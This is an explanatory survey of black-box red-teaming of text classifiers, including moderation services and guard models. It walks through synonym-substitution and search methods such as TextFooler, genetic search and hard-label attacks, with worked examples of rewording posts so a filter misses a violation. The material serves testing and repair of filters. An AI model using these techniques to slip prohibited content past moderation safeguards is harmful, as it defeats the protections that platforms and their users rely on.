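# Black-box red-teaming of text classifiers: synonym substitution, token insertion and universal triggers

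## What a black-box test of a text classifier involves

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters, tools that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the content filters that forums and chatbots use to hold back abusive or forbidden material. In all of these, a small change of wording can change the label even though the text still means the same. Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately looking for such failures. In black-box red-teaming, the tester sends texts to the classifier and reads its outputs without seeing how it works internally.

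The tester starts with a seed text that the classifier labels correctly. They then make changed versions, called variants, and look for one that the classifier labels incorrectly. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether a new label is wrong, because an edit that changes the text's meaning can make the new label correct.

### Score, threshold and verdict

A content filter uses a model to turn text into a number, the score, then compares the score with a cutoff, the threshold, to produce a verdict. Any developer can call OpenAI's *Moderation* service, which, according to its guide, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38.

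Guard models reach their score by a slightly different route. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe, and many of them answer with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before the word comes out, the model computes a raw number for each option, called a logit and written z below. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work in turning the two logits into a probability:

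p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Equal logits give a probability of 0.5, and an "unsafe" logit that is higher by 1 gives about 0.73. The verdict is "unsafe" if the probability reaches the threshold, which is a policy choice. Ding and colleagues' own model scores risk from 0 to 100, and they suggest thresholds of 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. The strict and moderate platforms would remove a post that scores 50, but the loose one would not.

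A tester needs to record the threshold along with the result, because an edit that moves a score from 50 to 35 flips the verdict at a threshold of 40 but not at 20 or 60. The tester also needs to record the model version, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

### Missed violations and false alarms

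To illustrate the errors a classifier can make, suppose a music forum forbids its members to resell tickets for more than the price printed on them. Members may sell at face value or below, give tickets away, and complain about scalpers. The rule prohibits the post "Two tickets for Saturday, face value 40 dollars, yours for 90 each" but allows "Can't make Saturday, so my two tickets are going at face value, 40 dollars each." The forum could enforce this rule without training its own classifier, since OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that classifies text against any written policy the user supplies.

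The filter misses a violation if it lets the first post through, and raises a false alarm if it flags the second, which is harmless. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts. No threshold avoids both errors unless the score ranks every violation above every harmless post, which real scores don't do. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On text, it ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

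Rewording can expose both kinds of error, because in both the score has responded to the wording when only the meaning should count. The tester looks for a version of the first post that still asks 90 dollars for a 40-dollar ticket but gets past the filter, and a version of the second that still asks face value but gets flagged. Research has focused more on missed violations. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of guard models that handle images as well as text, notes this about earlier work and looks for false alarms instead. Testing only for missed violations seems unwise if the goal is to repair the filter, because a retrained filter might catch every reworded scalping post simply by flagging every post that mentions a ticket.

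A paraphrase sometimes flips a guard model's label even when no one was searching for one that would. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and scored the results with six guard models. Their scale is reversed, so 1 is safest, and the threshold is 0.5. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41 and was labeled unsafe. Labels flipped in both directions. Depending on the model, between 36 and 75 percent of the responses confidently scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase on the other side of the threshold, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those confidently scored as safe. That gap needs some caution, because values of exactly 50, 60 and 75 percent for three of the models suggest that few responses fell into the unsafe group.

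### What the tester can see

In a black-box test, the tester can submit inputs and see the outputs but has no access to the model's weights, gradients or training data. A tester with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change anywhere in the input.

Black-box access comes in two forms. Under soft-label access, as *HQA-Attack* (2024) describes it, the output includes a probability for every label. Under hard-label access, the tester gets only the chosen label. Suppose the tester replaces one word in the scalper's post and the violation score falls from 0.93 to 0.71. The post is still flagged, but the tester knows that the edit helped and can build on it. Under hard-label access, the output is "flagged" both times, so the tester can't tell a useless edit from a nearly sufficient one.

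*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) argues that hard-label access is the realistic case because real systems seldom reveal their confidence scores. Which kind of access is realistic seems to depend on who is testing. An ordinary member of the ticket forum sees only whether a post appears. The people who run the filter can usually read its scores, and OpenAI's service returns scores to every developer who calls it. Someone testing a filter in order to fix it will often have soft-label access, and would then use a hard-label test mainly to estimate what an outsider could find.

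A tester also has a query budget, the maximum number of inputs that one search may send to the classifier. Rate limits and fees constrain this budget in practice. *LBA* (2026) is an attempt to make hard-label searches work when the budget is small.

The terminology is not quite settled. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a study of sentiment classifiers for Bangla, calls one of its methods "gray-box" because it queries the model to find which words matter most. The method does not use the model's weights or gradients, so it would more usually be called "black-box".

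### What counts as an adversarial example

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the word-substitution method TextFooler, give a compact formal definition. Write F for the classifier, x for the seed text and x' for the variant. Then x' is an adversarial example if

F(x') ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x') ≥ ε

The first condition requires the label to change. In the second, Sim scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the tester will accept. A tester typically computes Sim with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ahmed and colleagues set ε at 0.7.

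This definition does not include the correct label. Jin and colleagues address this with a separate requirement that human readers should still give the variant the same label as the original. Without that requirement, two things can go wrong. The classifier may have been mistaken about the seed text, in which case a flip may well be a correction, so a test has to start from texts that the classifier gets right. Or the variant may deserve a different label. Changing "yours for 90 each" to "yours for 40 each" in the scalper's post alters only one number, so a sentence encoder will very likely rate the two posts as close. The verdict moves from "flagged" to "allowed", and both conditions hold even though the filter was right both times.

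A fuller definition writes y(x) for the correct label of x under the written policy and asks for three things:

F(x) = y(x), y(x') = y(x), and F(x') ≠ y(x')

The middle condition uses Sim as a proxy for label preservation, because a program can compute Sim but has no sure way to compute the true label y. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) instead defines the error against the true label, and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the variant the same true label as the original in its notation. Both papers assume that the edit leaves the label unchanged, but in a real test somebody has to check this.

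Even a perfect measure of meaning would not show whether a substitution leaves the correct label unchanged. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The more common problem is that substitutions change the meaning. In one of their film-review examples, the search replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The search counted this as a success, although most readers would probably agree with the negative label.

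### Goal, transformation, constraints, search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show with *TextAttack*, an open-source toolkit, that published methods for finding variants can all be built from the same four parts, however different they look. The goal function checks the classifier's output to see whether a variant has succeeded. The transformation generates possible changes to the text. The constraints are tests that a variant must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the seed text. The search method picks which of the remaining variants to send to the classifier, and in what order.

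In one published film-review example, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 percent confidence.

The goal is any label other than positive. Roth and colleagues point out that with only two labels this means negative, whereas with more labels a tester must choose between an untargeted goal (any wrong label) and a targeted one (a particular wrong label). The transformation replaces a word with a near-synonym. For "perfect", imagine the candidates are "ideal", "spotless", "perfectly" and "imperfect", though a real set would be longer. A constraint on part of speech removes "perfectly", and a minimum similarity should remove "imperfect", though similarity measures do not always catch opposites. Another constraint protects very common words, such as "by" and "the". Suppose the search starts with the first word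 and tries "ideal", and the label stays positive. It then tries "spotless", and the classifier returns negative with 100 percent confidence, which meets the goal and ends the search. A human reader would call both sentences praise, so this flip is a real error.

With five words, a tester could try every version, but longer texts have too many. Jin and colleagues start with up to 50 candidate replacements per word. A review with ten replaceable words and 50 candidates for each has 51 to the tenth power possible versions, counting the original word as an option in each position, or about 100 million billion. The tester therefore needs a search that can find versions that flip the classifier's label while checking only a tiny fraction of the total.

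The division is also useful for comparing methods. Of the 16 that the toolkit offered in 2020, eight share the same basic search, which ranks the words by importance and changes the most important first, but they differ in the other parts. Roth and colleagues organized their survey around the parts because many published methods differ from an earlier one in a single part. A higher success rate may come from a better search or merely from looser constraints, and researchers have disputed published rates on this point.

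### The basic measures

Four numbers turn up in almost every study:

- Attack success rate: the share of attempted seed texts for which the search finds a variant that flips the classifier and meets the stated constraints.
- After-attack accuracy: the classifier's accuracy on the test texts once each successful variant has replaced its seed text.
- Share of words changed: the number of changed words divided by the length of the text.
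- Number of queries: how many inputs the search sends to the classifier for one seed text, usually given as an average.

Accuracy after the attack and the attack's success rate give much the same information. In Jin and colleagues' test of BERT on short film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. If the search attempts every review the classifier originally got right, the success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87 percent. The variants changed 16.7 percent of the words on average, and the search needed 166 queries for a review of about 20 words.

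Query counts depend on whether repeated inputs are included. In a second paper on the toolkit, Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) measured averages of 1,029 and 3,745 queries per text for two methods in *TextAttack*. Of these, 736 and 3,080 repeated an input whose answer the toolkit had already stored, so only 293 and 665 had to reach the classifier, and these smaller numbers are the ones that matter to a tester with a tight budget.

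A tester can compute all four measures without knowing the correct label of any variant. On the ticket forum, a search that only changed 90 to 40 could achieve a high success rate with one changed word and a few queries, without finding any errors in the filter.

### From film reviews to guard models

The earliest work, by Papernot and colleagues in 2016, used the model's internals to choose word replacements and, as Huq and Pervin note, did not keep the text meaningful or grammatical. The following year Hosseini and colleagues lowered the scores of Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google and Jigsaw, with simple misspellings and no systematic search. Black-box searches for substitutes that keep the meaning began with Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018). In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, they changed a film-review classifier's label on 97 percent of the reviews they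 attempted while changing at most a fifth of the words. They also asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the variants, and 92.3 percent of the answers matched the original label. Jin and colleagues extended word substitution to BERT in 2019. In 2020 the TextAttack toolkit combined existing methods, and hard-label searches for text appeared. More recent studies test filters. Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models with paraphrases in November 2025, and in September 2026 Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated a 2025 study of hate-speech detectors that had included adversarial rewording. They concluded that the original study had slightly overestimated the weaknesses but was right overall, and that OpenAI's newer moderation model withstood the adversarial campaigns slightly better than its predecessor.

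## Where substitute words come from

A word-substitution search can only try the words in its candidate set, so the source of those words limits what a test can find. Most published methods get candidates from a synonym dictionary, neighbors in a word embedding, or a masked language model. Some recent methods prompt a large language model instead. Roth and colleagues called the choice of method an open problem in 2021, and it still seems to be one.

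In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked which substitute words the usual sources supply. A useful test case from the paper is the film review "I highly recommend it".

### WordNet

WordNet is a lexical database of English that lists the senses of each word and, for each sense, the words that share it. A program can look up a word and get back its synonyms.

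PWWS, a widely used method from 2019, merges the synonyms of every sense of a word, so its candidate set can include words that don't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee give two senses for "recommend": "express a good opinion of", whose only synonym is "commend", and "push for something", whose synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS includes all three as candidates, even when a reviewer writes "I highly recommend it" and means the first sense. "I highly commend it" is a little stiff but still praise, whereas "I highly urge it" doesn't work.

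Chiang and Lee suggest first identifying the sense in which a word is used, then taking substitutes only from the synonym set for that sense. For "recommend", this leaves a single candidate, so a search has very little to choose from.

### Counter-fitted word embeddings

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts where the word appears in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. To find substitutes for "recommend", a program takes as many of the words with the nearest vectors as the tester wants.

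Unfortunately, words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbors of "expensive" in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings.

Counter-fitting, their remedy, adjusts an existing embedding using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With d for the distance before the adjustment and d' for the distance after it, the method adds up three kinds of penalty:

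- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d'). This pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles.
- For each synonym pair, d'. This pulls the two words together.
- For each pair of words that started as close neighbors, max(0, d' − d). This discourages the method from separating them, and so preserves what the embedding learned from text.

The program then moves the vectors in small steps to reduce the total. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.2, their antonym penalty is 0.8, and it shrinks as they move apart. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbors of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

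Some errors remained in their tests, where the adjusted vectors still made "bride" and "groom" much more similar than human raters did. Roth and colleagues point out a deeper limitation, which is that each word has only one vector. "Recommend" therefore has the same neighbors whether a reviewer is praising a film or a doctor is advising rest. TextFooler takes its substitutes from these vectors, and *PivotAttack* (2026), a hard-label method, still does.

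### Masked language models

A masked language model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. A tester can hide "recommend", give the model "I highly ___ it", and take the most probable fillers as candidates. The fillers tend to be grammatical because the model uses the context. Roth and colleagues note that the fillers are also seldom unusual words that would look suspicious.

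The weakness of mask-filling is that the model isn't given the word it is replacing, so its suggestions may fit the sentence but change the meaning. In "I highly ___ it", the model could easily rank "doubt" above "commend". On the ticket forum, it could fill "yours for ___ each" with any price, including one that would make the post legitimate. For this reason, *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), a method for models that combine images and text, uses counter-fitted vectors and turns to mask-filling only for words that have no vector. Even fillers that keep the general meaning may lose detail. *SLAM* (2026), a study of watermarks for generated text, describes BERT's top choices as fluent but vaguer than the original, and WordNet's as awkward but rare.

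The other technique leaves "recommend" in place and has the model predict the word at that position. The original word usually ranks first, and the next most likely words become the candidates. In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) observed that this has the opposite fault, because the predictions stay so close to the original that they are mostly its other forms, such as "recommends", or synonyms.

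Their own method gives the model the original sentence followed by a copy with the blank. It still produced some antonyms, which they removed using WordNet. In a survey, respondents chose the method's suggestions in 44 percent of answers, compared with 33 percent for substitutes written by human annotators. This is weak evidence, since the 21 respondents were all close colleagues.

### What the candidate sets contain

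Chiang and Lee first examined the word swaps in 4,140 PWWS variants of news items, all of which had changed the topic that a BERT classifier assigned. Of the 26,600 substitutes, 20.2 percent were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence, and 75.4 percent were synonyms of it in some other sense. Most of the rest were other grammatical forms of the same word. An appendix gives slightly different figures for the same swaps, 16.2 and 73.2 percent. In one variant, "Wins Grant to Study" became "profits yield to bailiwick". In another, a scientist's analysis of a politician's blood became an analysis of his "lineage".

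They then took words that TextFooler had replaced in the same kind of news items and generated 30 candidates for each word from the other three sources. The average contents of a 30-word list were:

| Source | Synonym, same sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, filling a blank | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
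| BERT, word left in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Mask-filling returns an average of 0.08 sense-matched synonyms per list, or about one for every 12 words a tester looks up. The embedding does better and returns no antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to prevent. The highest possible averages are also low. For example, WordNet has only one sense-matched synonym for "recommend" in the film review, so even an ideal list of 30 would score 1.

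The last column therefore matters most, and it contains both good and poor substitutes. For "Team" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the embedding returned "squad" and "group" but also "appliance" and "computers". Filling the blank gave "google" and "helicopter". For "Sets", the embedding returned "gambling" and "toys", while BERT with the word left in place returned "announces". That is not a synonym, but it would work almost as well in the headline and would leave the story's topic, and so the correct label, unchanged.

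### Is WordNet too narrow a standard?

People don't seem to limit themselves to WordNet synonyms when they replace words, although Chiang and Lee consider a substitute valid only if it is at least a WordNet synonym. In *What Substitutes Tell Us*, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014) had crowd workers replace more than 15,000 words in news and fiction without changing the meaning. Only 9.4 percent of the replacements were WordNet synonyms of the original in any sense. About 20 percent were more general or more specific terms, and 68.9 percent had no close link to the original in WordNet. Careless work explains little of this, because a manual check of ten nouns and verbs found only 38 errors among 1,398 substitutes.

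WordNet mainly lacks links between words, rather than the words themselves. Only 2.1 percent of the replacements in Kremer and colleagues' data were missing from it, although *OpenGloss* (2025), which presents a much larger synthetic dictionary, reports that WordNet covers only 37.1 percent of a standard English word list. Another reason the embedding scores badly in the audit is that the synonym pairs used in counter-fitting came from a database of paraphrases, not from WordNet.

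The substitutes people choose also sometimes cross WordNet's sense boundaries. Among the replacements that were synonyms or immediate neighbors in WordNet's hierarchy, Kremer and colleagues found that 20 to 25 percent belonged to a different sense from the best-fitting one. Some of the PWWS swaps that Chiang and Lee counted as wrong-sense are therefore probably acceptable. But they counted about three quarters of the swaps as wrong-sense, a much higher share than in the human data, and some, such as "bailiwick", are clearly unacceptable.

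A stricter test of human judgment supports the opposite conclusion. *Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) asked annotators whether they would use a substitute if they were writing the sentence themselves. The annotators judged about 61 candidates per word, drawn from a thesaurus and from Kremer and colleagues' data. On average, only 4.1 candidates per word were accepted by more than half of the annotators, although 21.4 were accepted by at least one. The annotators also rejected about three quarters of the crowd workers' replacements. By the majority standard, even a very good source is unlikely to fill more than four or five of 30 places with acceptable words.

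Chiang and Lee's figures probably understate the number of usable candidates, perhaps by several times, but most of a 30-word list is probably still unusable. Although shortening the list would help, researchers rarely do it because, as Chiang and Lee note, it often lowers the attack success rate. They rely instead on constraints to remove bad candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that the usual similarity and grammar constraints let many through.

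### Asking a large language model

A tester can also give a large language model the sentence, point out the word, and ask for replacements that fit. *ProLex* (2024) tests GPT-4 this way and scores its first ten suggestions. In principle this avoids the main faults of the older sources, because the model has both the word and its context. For the film review it might return "endorse", which is in neither of the WordNet sets above.

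The clearest evidence based on human judgments comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared the top ten candidates from several systems with the words their annotators had accepted. They combined precision and recall into a score out of 100. BERT scored 10.7 when the original word was blanked out and 15.7 when it was left in place, while GPT-3 scored 22.7. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than current models, so the gap between BERT and the best systems may well be wider now.

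Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle which source gives the best substitute words. In *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking*, Liu and Henao (2025) found that a model they had trained to substitute words outperformed both masked models such as BERT and large language models such as GPT-4. Their task was to improve a sentence, which is not quite the same as preserving its meaning. They also measured quality with another language model's probabilities instead of human ratings, and had trained their own model to do well on that measure. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) does use human ratings, and the language model did better than people. After raters compared rewritten statements with summaries of the originals, the researchers excluded 70 of 293 human rewrites for drifting from the meaning and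 none of the model's. But a model that rewrites a whole statement can adjust the words around a change, which a single-word swap can't do.

A model's list of substitutes may also be incomplete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models judge whether an item belongs to a set with how well they list the whole set. On word lists with mechanically checkable answers, the smallest model of one family scored 0.60 at judging and 0.26 at listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. Letting models reason first closed the gap where a compact rule defined the set, but no such rule defines the acceptable substitutes for a word. Synonymy may be particularly hard for models. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that three language models represented it worse than other relations between words, such as that between a general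 term and a specific one.

This suggests collecting candidates elsewhere and using the language model to judge them. Chen and colleagues found no benefit when a model checked candidates it had sampled itself, so the pool should probably come from a thesaurus or an embedding. Lee and colleagues' results offer some support. On a more lenient version of their score, a thesaurus got 12.0 in its default order and 25.6 when BERT reordered it to suit the context. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly has a model pick contextual synonyms from up to 100 supplied candidates. The choice of model matters there, because one with about a billion parameters returned no synonyms for roughly two thirds of the words.

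Generating and judging candidates uses none of the query budget, because neither step queries the classifier under test. The search uses queries only when it tries the candidates on that classifier.

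## How a search decides which words to change

Once a search has candidates for each position, it has to decide which positions to change and in what order. Under soft-label access, searches most commonly measure how much each word affects the classifier's output, then change the most important words first. The standard example is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019.

### TextFooler, step by step

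TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and sends the shortened text to the classifier. Write X for the text, Y for its label, F_Y(X) for the score of that label, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label is still Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the formula adds the rise in Z's score:

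I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

For example, a two-label classifier might rate the invented review "A dull film with a predictable plot" negative with a score of 0.81. Deleting "predictable" lowers the score to 0.66. The label stays negative, so the importance of "predictable" is the drop of 0.15. Deleting "dull" lowers the negative score to 0.46. Because the two labels' scores add up to 1, the positive score rises from 0.19 to 0.54, and the label changes to positive. The importance of "dull" is then the drop in the negative score plus the rise in the positive score, or 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70.

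The extra term can change the order of the words only when there are more than two labels. With two, a deletion that changes the label always lowers the original label's score further than one that doesn't. Suppose a news classifier gives "world" a score of 0.40 and three other topics 0.20 each. Deleting one word lowers "world" to 0.31 and spreads the difference evenly over the other topics, so the label stays the same and the word's importance is 0.09. Deleting a different word instead lowers "world" only to 0.33 but raises "business" to 0.35. This changes the label, so the word's importance is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22, and the search tries it first.

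The replacement stage then runs as follows:

1. Remove very common words, such as "a" and "with", from the list and sort the rest by importance.
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 neighbors from the counter-fitted embedding and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the text and discard any that takes the sentence similarity below the minimum.
4. Send all the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the seed text and stop.
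5. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers the score most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

Suppose three candidates for "dull" in the review above pass the constraints. None flips the verdict, but "drab" lowers the score most, to 0.58, so the search keeps it. For "predictable", the candidate "foreseeable" lowers the score to 0.55 and "formulaic" lowers it to 0.47, which flips the verdict. The search returns "A drab film with a formulaic plot", which a reader would still call negative. The search took 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates.

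This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never undoes a choice. Once "drab" is in the text it stays there, even if a different pair of words would have flipped the label with less damage to the meaning. Jin and colleagues describe the similarity check as comparing each variant with the seed text, but their pseudocode compares it with the current version, which would let the meaning drift a little at every step.

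The results drew a lot of attention in 2019 because BERT was then among the best text classifiers. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent by changing 6.1 percent of the words, using 1,134 queries on average. The fall from 86.0 to 11.5 percent mentioned earlier was on MR, a collection of short reviews. A fake-news classifier remained slightly more accurate under attack, falling from 97.8 to 19.3 percent, and the search needed 4,403 queries per article. Jin and colleagues noticed that the search could easily get a real article labeled fake but had much more trouble getting a fake one labeled real. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and stricter constraints remove most of the successes.

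### How much the ranking is worth

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing words at random instead, while changing the same share of the text. With random selection, BERT's accuracy fell to 68.3 percent on MR and 80.8 percent on news topics, compared with 11.5 and 12.5 percent with the ranking. They concluded that the ranking was crucial.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, got a very different result. Also attacking BERT on MR, they found a success rate of 17.0 percent with TextFooler's deletion ranking and 17.6 percent with a random order. (Both rates are low because their constraints were strict.)

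The two results are probably compatible. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that could change, so a random search that began with unimportant words soon ran out of changes. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it had tried every word, and in a 20-word review, a random search soon reaches the important ones. Ranking helped more on Yelp's longer reviews, where the success rate was 33.7 percent with ranking and 29.9 percent without it. When the candidates came from HowNet, a database of word meanings that gave the search many more options, the rates were 91.9 and 72.3 percent. Ranking therefore seems to matter most when the text is long or the tester wants few changes.

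Deletion ranking uses one query per word before the search replaces anything. On MR, a successful search took 29 queries on average with deletion ranking and 12 in random order. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion ranking still did better at all but the smallest query budgets.

### Ranking the words of a long text

For a text of 200 words, TextFooler makes 200 queries before it tries any replacements. Deleting several words at once can reduce that number. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and splits it again until one word is left. This takes about 16 queries for 200 words, but it can miss an important word in the less important half.

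*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two approaches. Hybrid Select splits the text into N segments, then keeps splitting the most influential segment until it is no longer than a set share of the text, usually 10 percent. It then tests each word in that segment. With N = 3, the search narrows a 200-word text to segments of about 67, 22 and then 7 words, so finding the first word to change takes about 16 queries. A sentence-level version makes the first split at sentence boundaries.

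Dynamic Select instead chooses N according to the length of the text. It sorts a separate set of texts into five length groups and finds the N that needed the fewest queries in each group.

The reduction in queries over a whole search is much smaller than one would expect from those figures, because the search also uses queries to test replacements and repeats the selection for each further word. On IMDB, against DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the sentence-level method reduced the average from 425 queries to 362, or about 15 percent. The success rate fell from 99 to 98 percent, and the share of words changed rose from 7 to 9 percent. Belde and colleagues report reductions of up to 25.82 percent, but their example, a fall from 484 queries to 362, compares the method with BinarySelect, which needed more queries on these texts than testing every word did.

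The benefit also depends on the target. Against Llama 3 on IMDB, testing every word took 430 queries and the best combination of the new methods took 415. In the DistilBERT test, Dynamic Select on its own took 456 queries, more than testing every word. On short reviews, the word-level hybrid saved about ten queries per text, while the sentence-level version often needed more than the baseline, presumably because many of these reviews are a single sentence. A tester checking long forum posts could reasonably try the hybrid first, but there are few queries to save on posts of one or two sentences.

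### Searches that keep several versions

A greedy search can get stuck because it commits to one version of the text. A genetic search keeps a whole population of versions and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues introduced this approach for word substitution, and their algorithm works like this:

1. Make 60 variants of the seed text by changing one word in each. The program picks the word at random, favoring words with many close neighbors. It takes up to eight neighbors, keeps the four that a language model finds most plausible in context, and uses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.
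2. Score each variant by the classifier's score for the wrong label. If the best variant already gets that label, stop.
3. Otherwise, carry the best variant over unchanged and fill the rest of the next generation with "children". Each child has two parents, chosen with a preference for high scores, and takes each of its words at random from one parent or the other.
4. Change one more word in each child, as in step 1, and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

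Suppose one variant of the earlier review has "drab" in place of "dull" and another has "formulaic" in place of "predictable". Neither variant changes the classifier's prediction alone, but a child can inherit both substitutions. A weak variant can also survive for a few generations and later pass on a useful word.

Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97 percent success rate for their genetic search on IMDB, compared with 52 percent for their greedy baseline. The baseline repeatedly made the same kind of one-word change to a single text, choosing the words at random, so the comparison doesn't show that a genetic search beats one that ranks the words.

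Yoo and colleagues compared the methods using the same candidates and constraints. They included a fuller greedy search, which tries every candidate in every position before each change, and beam search, which does the same but keeps the best few versions at each step. They also tested particle swarm optimization, another population method, which mixes each version with the best ones found so far. The table shows some of their results for BERT with candidates from the counter-fitted embedding. The query counts are averages over successful searches.

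| Search | MR, success | MR, queries | Yelp, success | Yelp, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% | 12 | 29.9% | 61 |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 29 | 33.7% | 189 |
| Full greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 21.8% | 175 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic search | 21.8% | 516 | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The gap in the number of queries widens with text length because a ranked search goes through the positions once, while full greedy and beam searches go through all the remaining positions again after every change. With ten candidates per word, a ranked search of a 20-word text needs at most 220 queries and a full greedy search at most 2,100. For 200 words, the limits are 2,200 and 201,000. Real searches usually stop long before reaching these limits, but Yoo and colleagues measured the same pattern.

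They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search for anything longer. The genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 of their 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

Morris and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to settle a question about TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had reported a success rate of 99.7 percent on IMDB, against 97 percent for the genetic search, which seemed to favor ranking. But TextFooler also accepted looser substitutes. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR under equal constraints, with these results:

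| Constraints | Ranked search, success | Ranked search, queries | Genetic search, success | Genetic search, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |

So the genetic search was slightly better at finding variants, and TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its constraints. But under the strict constraints, the genetic search flipped only about 14 more reviews per thousand and used more than 160 times as many queries per text. The choice of constraints mattered far more than the choice of search, making a difference of about 80 percentage points. The ranked search is the sensible default for most testers, and the extra queries are probably better used on more seed texts.

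### When the classifier returns only a label

The importance formula requires the classifier's scores. Under hard-label access, most deletions leave the label unchanged, so nearly every word ties for the lowest importance and a search that starts from the seed text has no signal to guide it.

Most hard-label methods therefore begin by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips, even if the text then reads badly. They then work back toward the seed text by restoring original words or finding closer synonyms, checking that the label stays flipped. Each answer is now informative because it shows whether the search can undo a particular change without losing the flip. But as *PivotAttack* points out, the search starts far from the seed text and can use up its budget on the way back.

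*PivotAttack* instead starts from the seed text and looks for a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a group, the program leaves those words alone, randomly alters the others many times, and counts how often the label stays the same. It starts with single words and adds one at a time until the label stays the same often enough. In one film review example, the group needed both "great" and "character" because "great" alone was not enough. The program then replaces the words in the group with synonyms.

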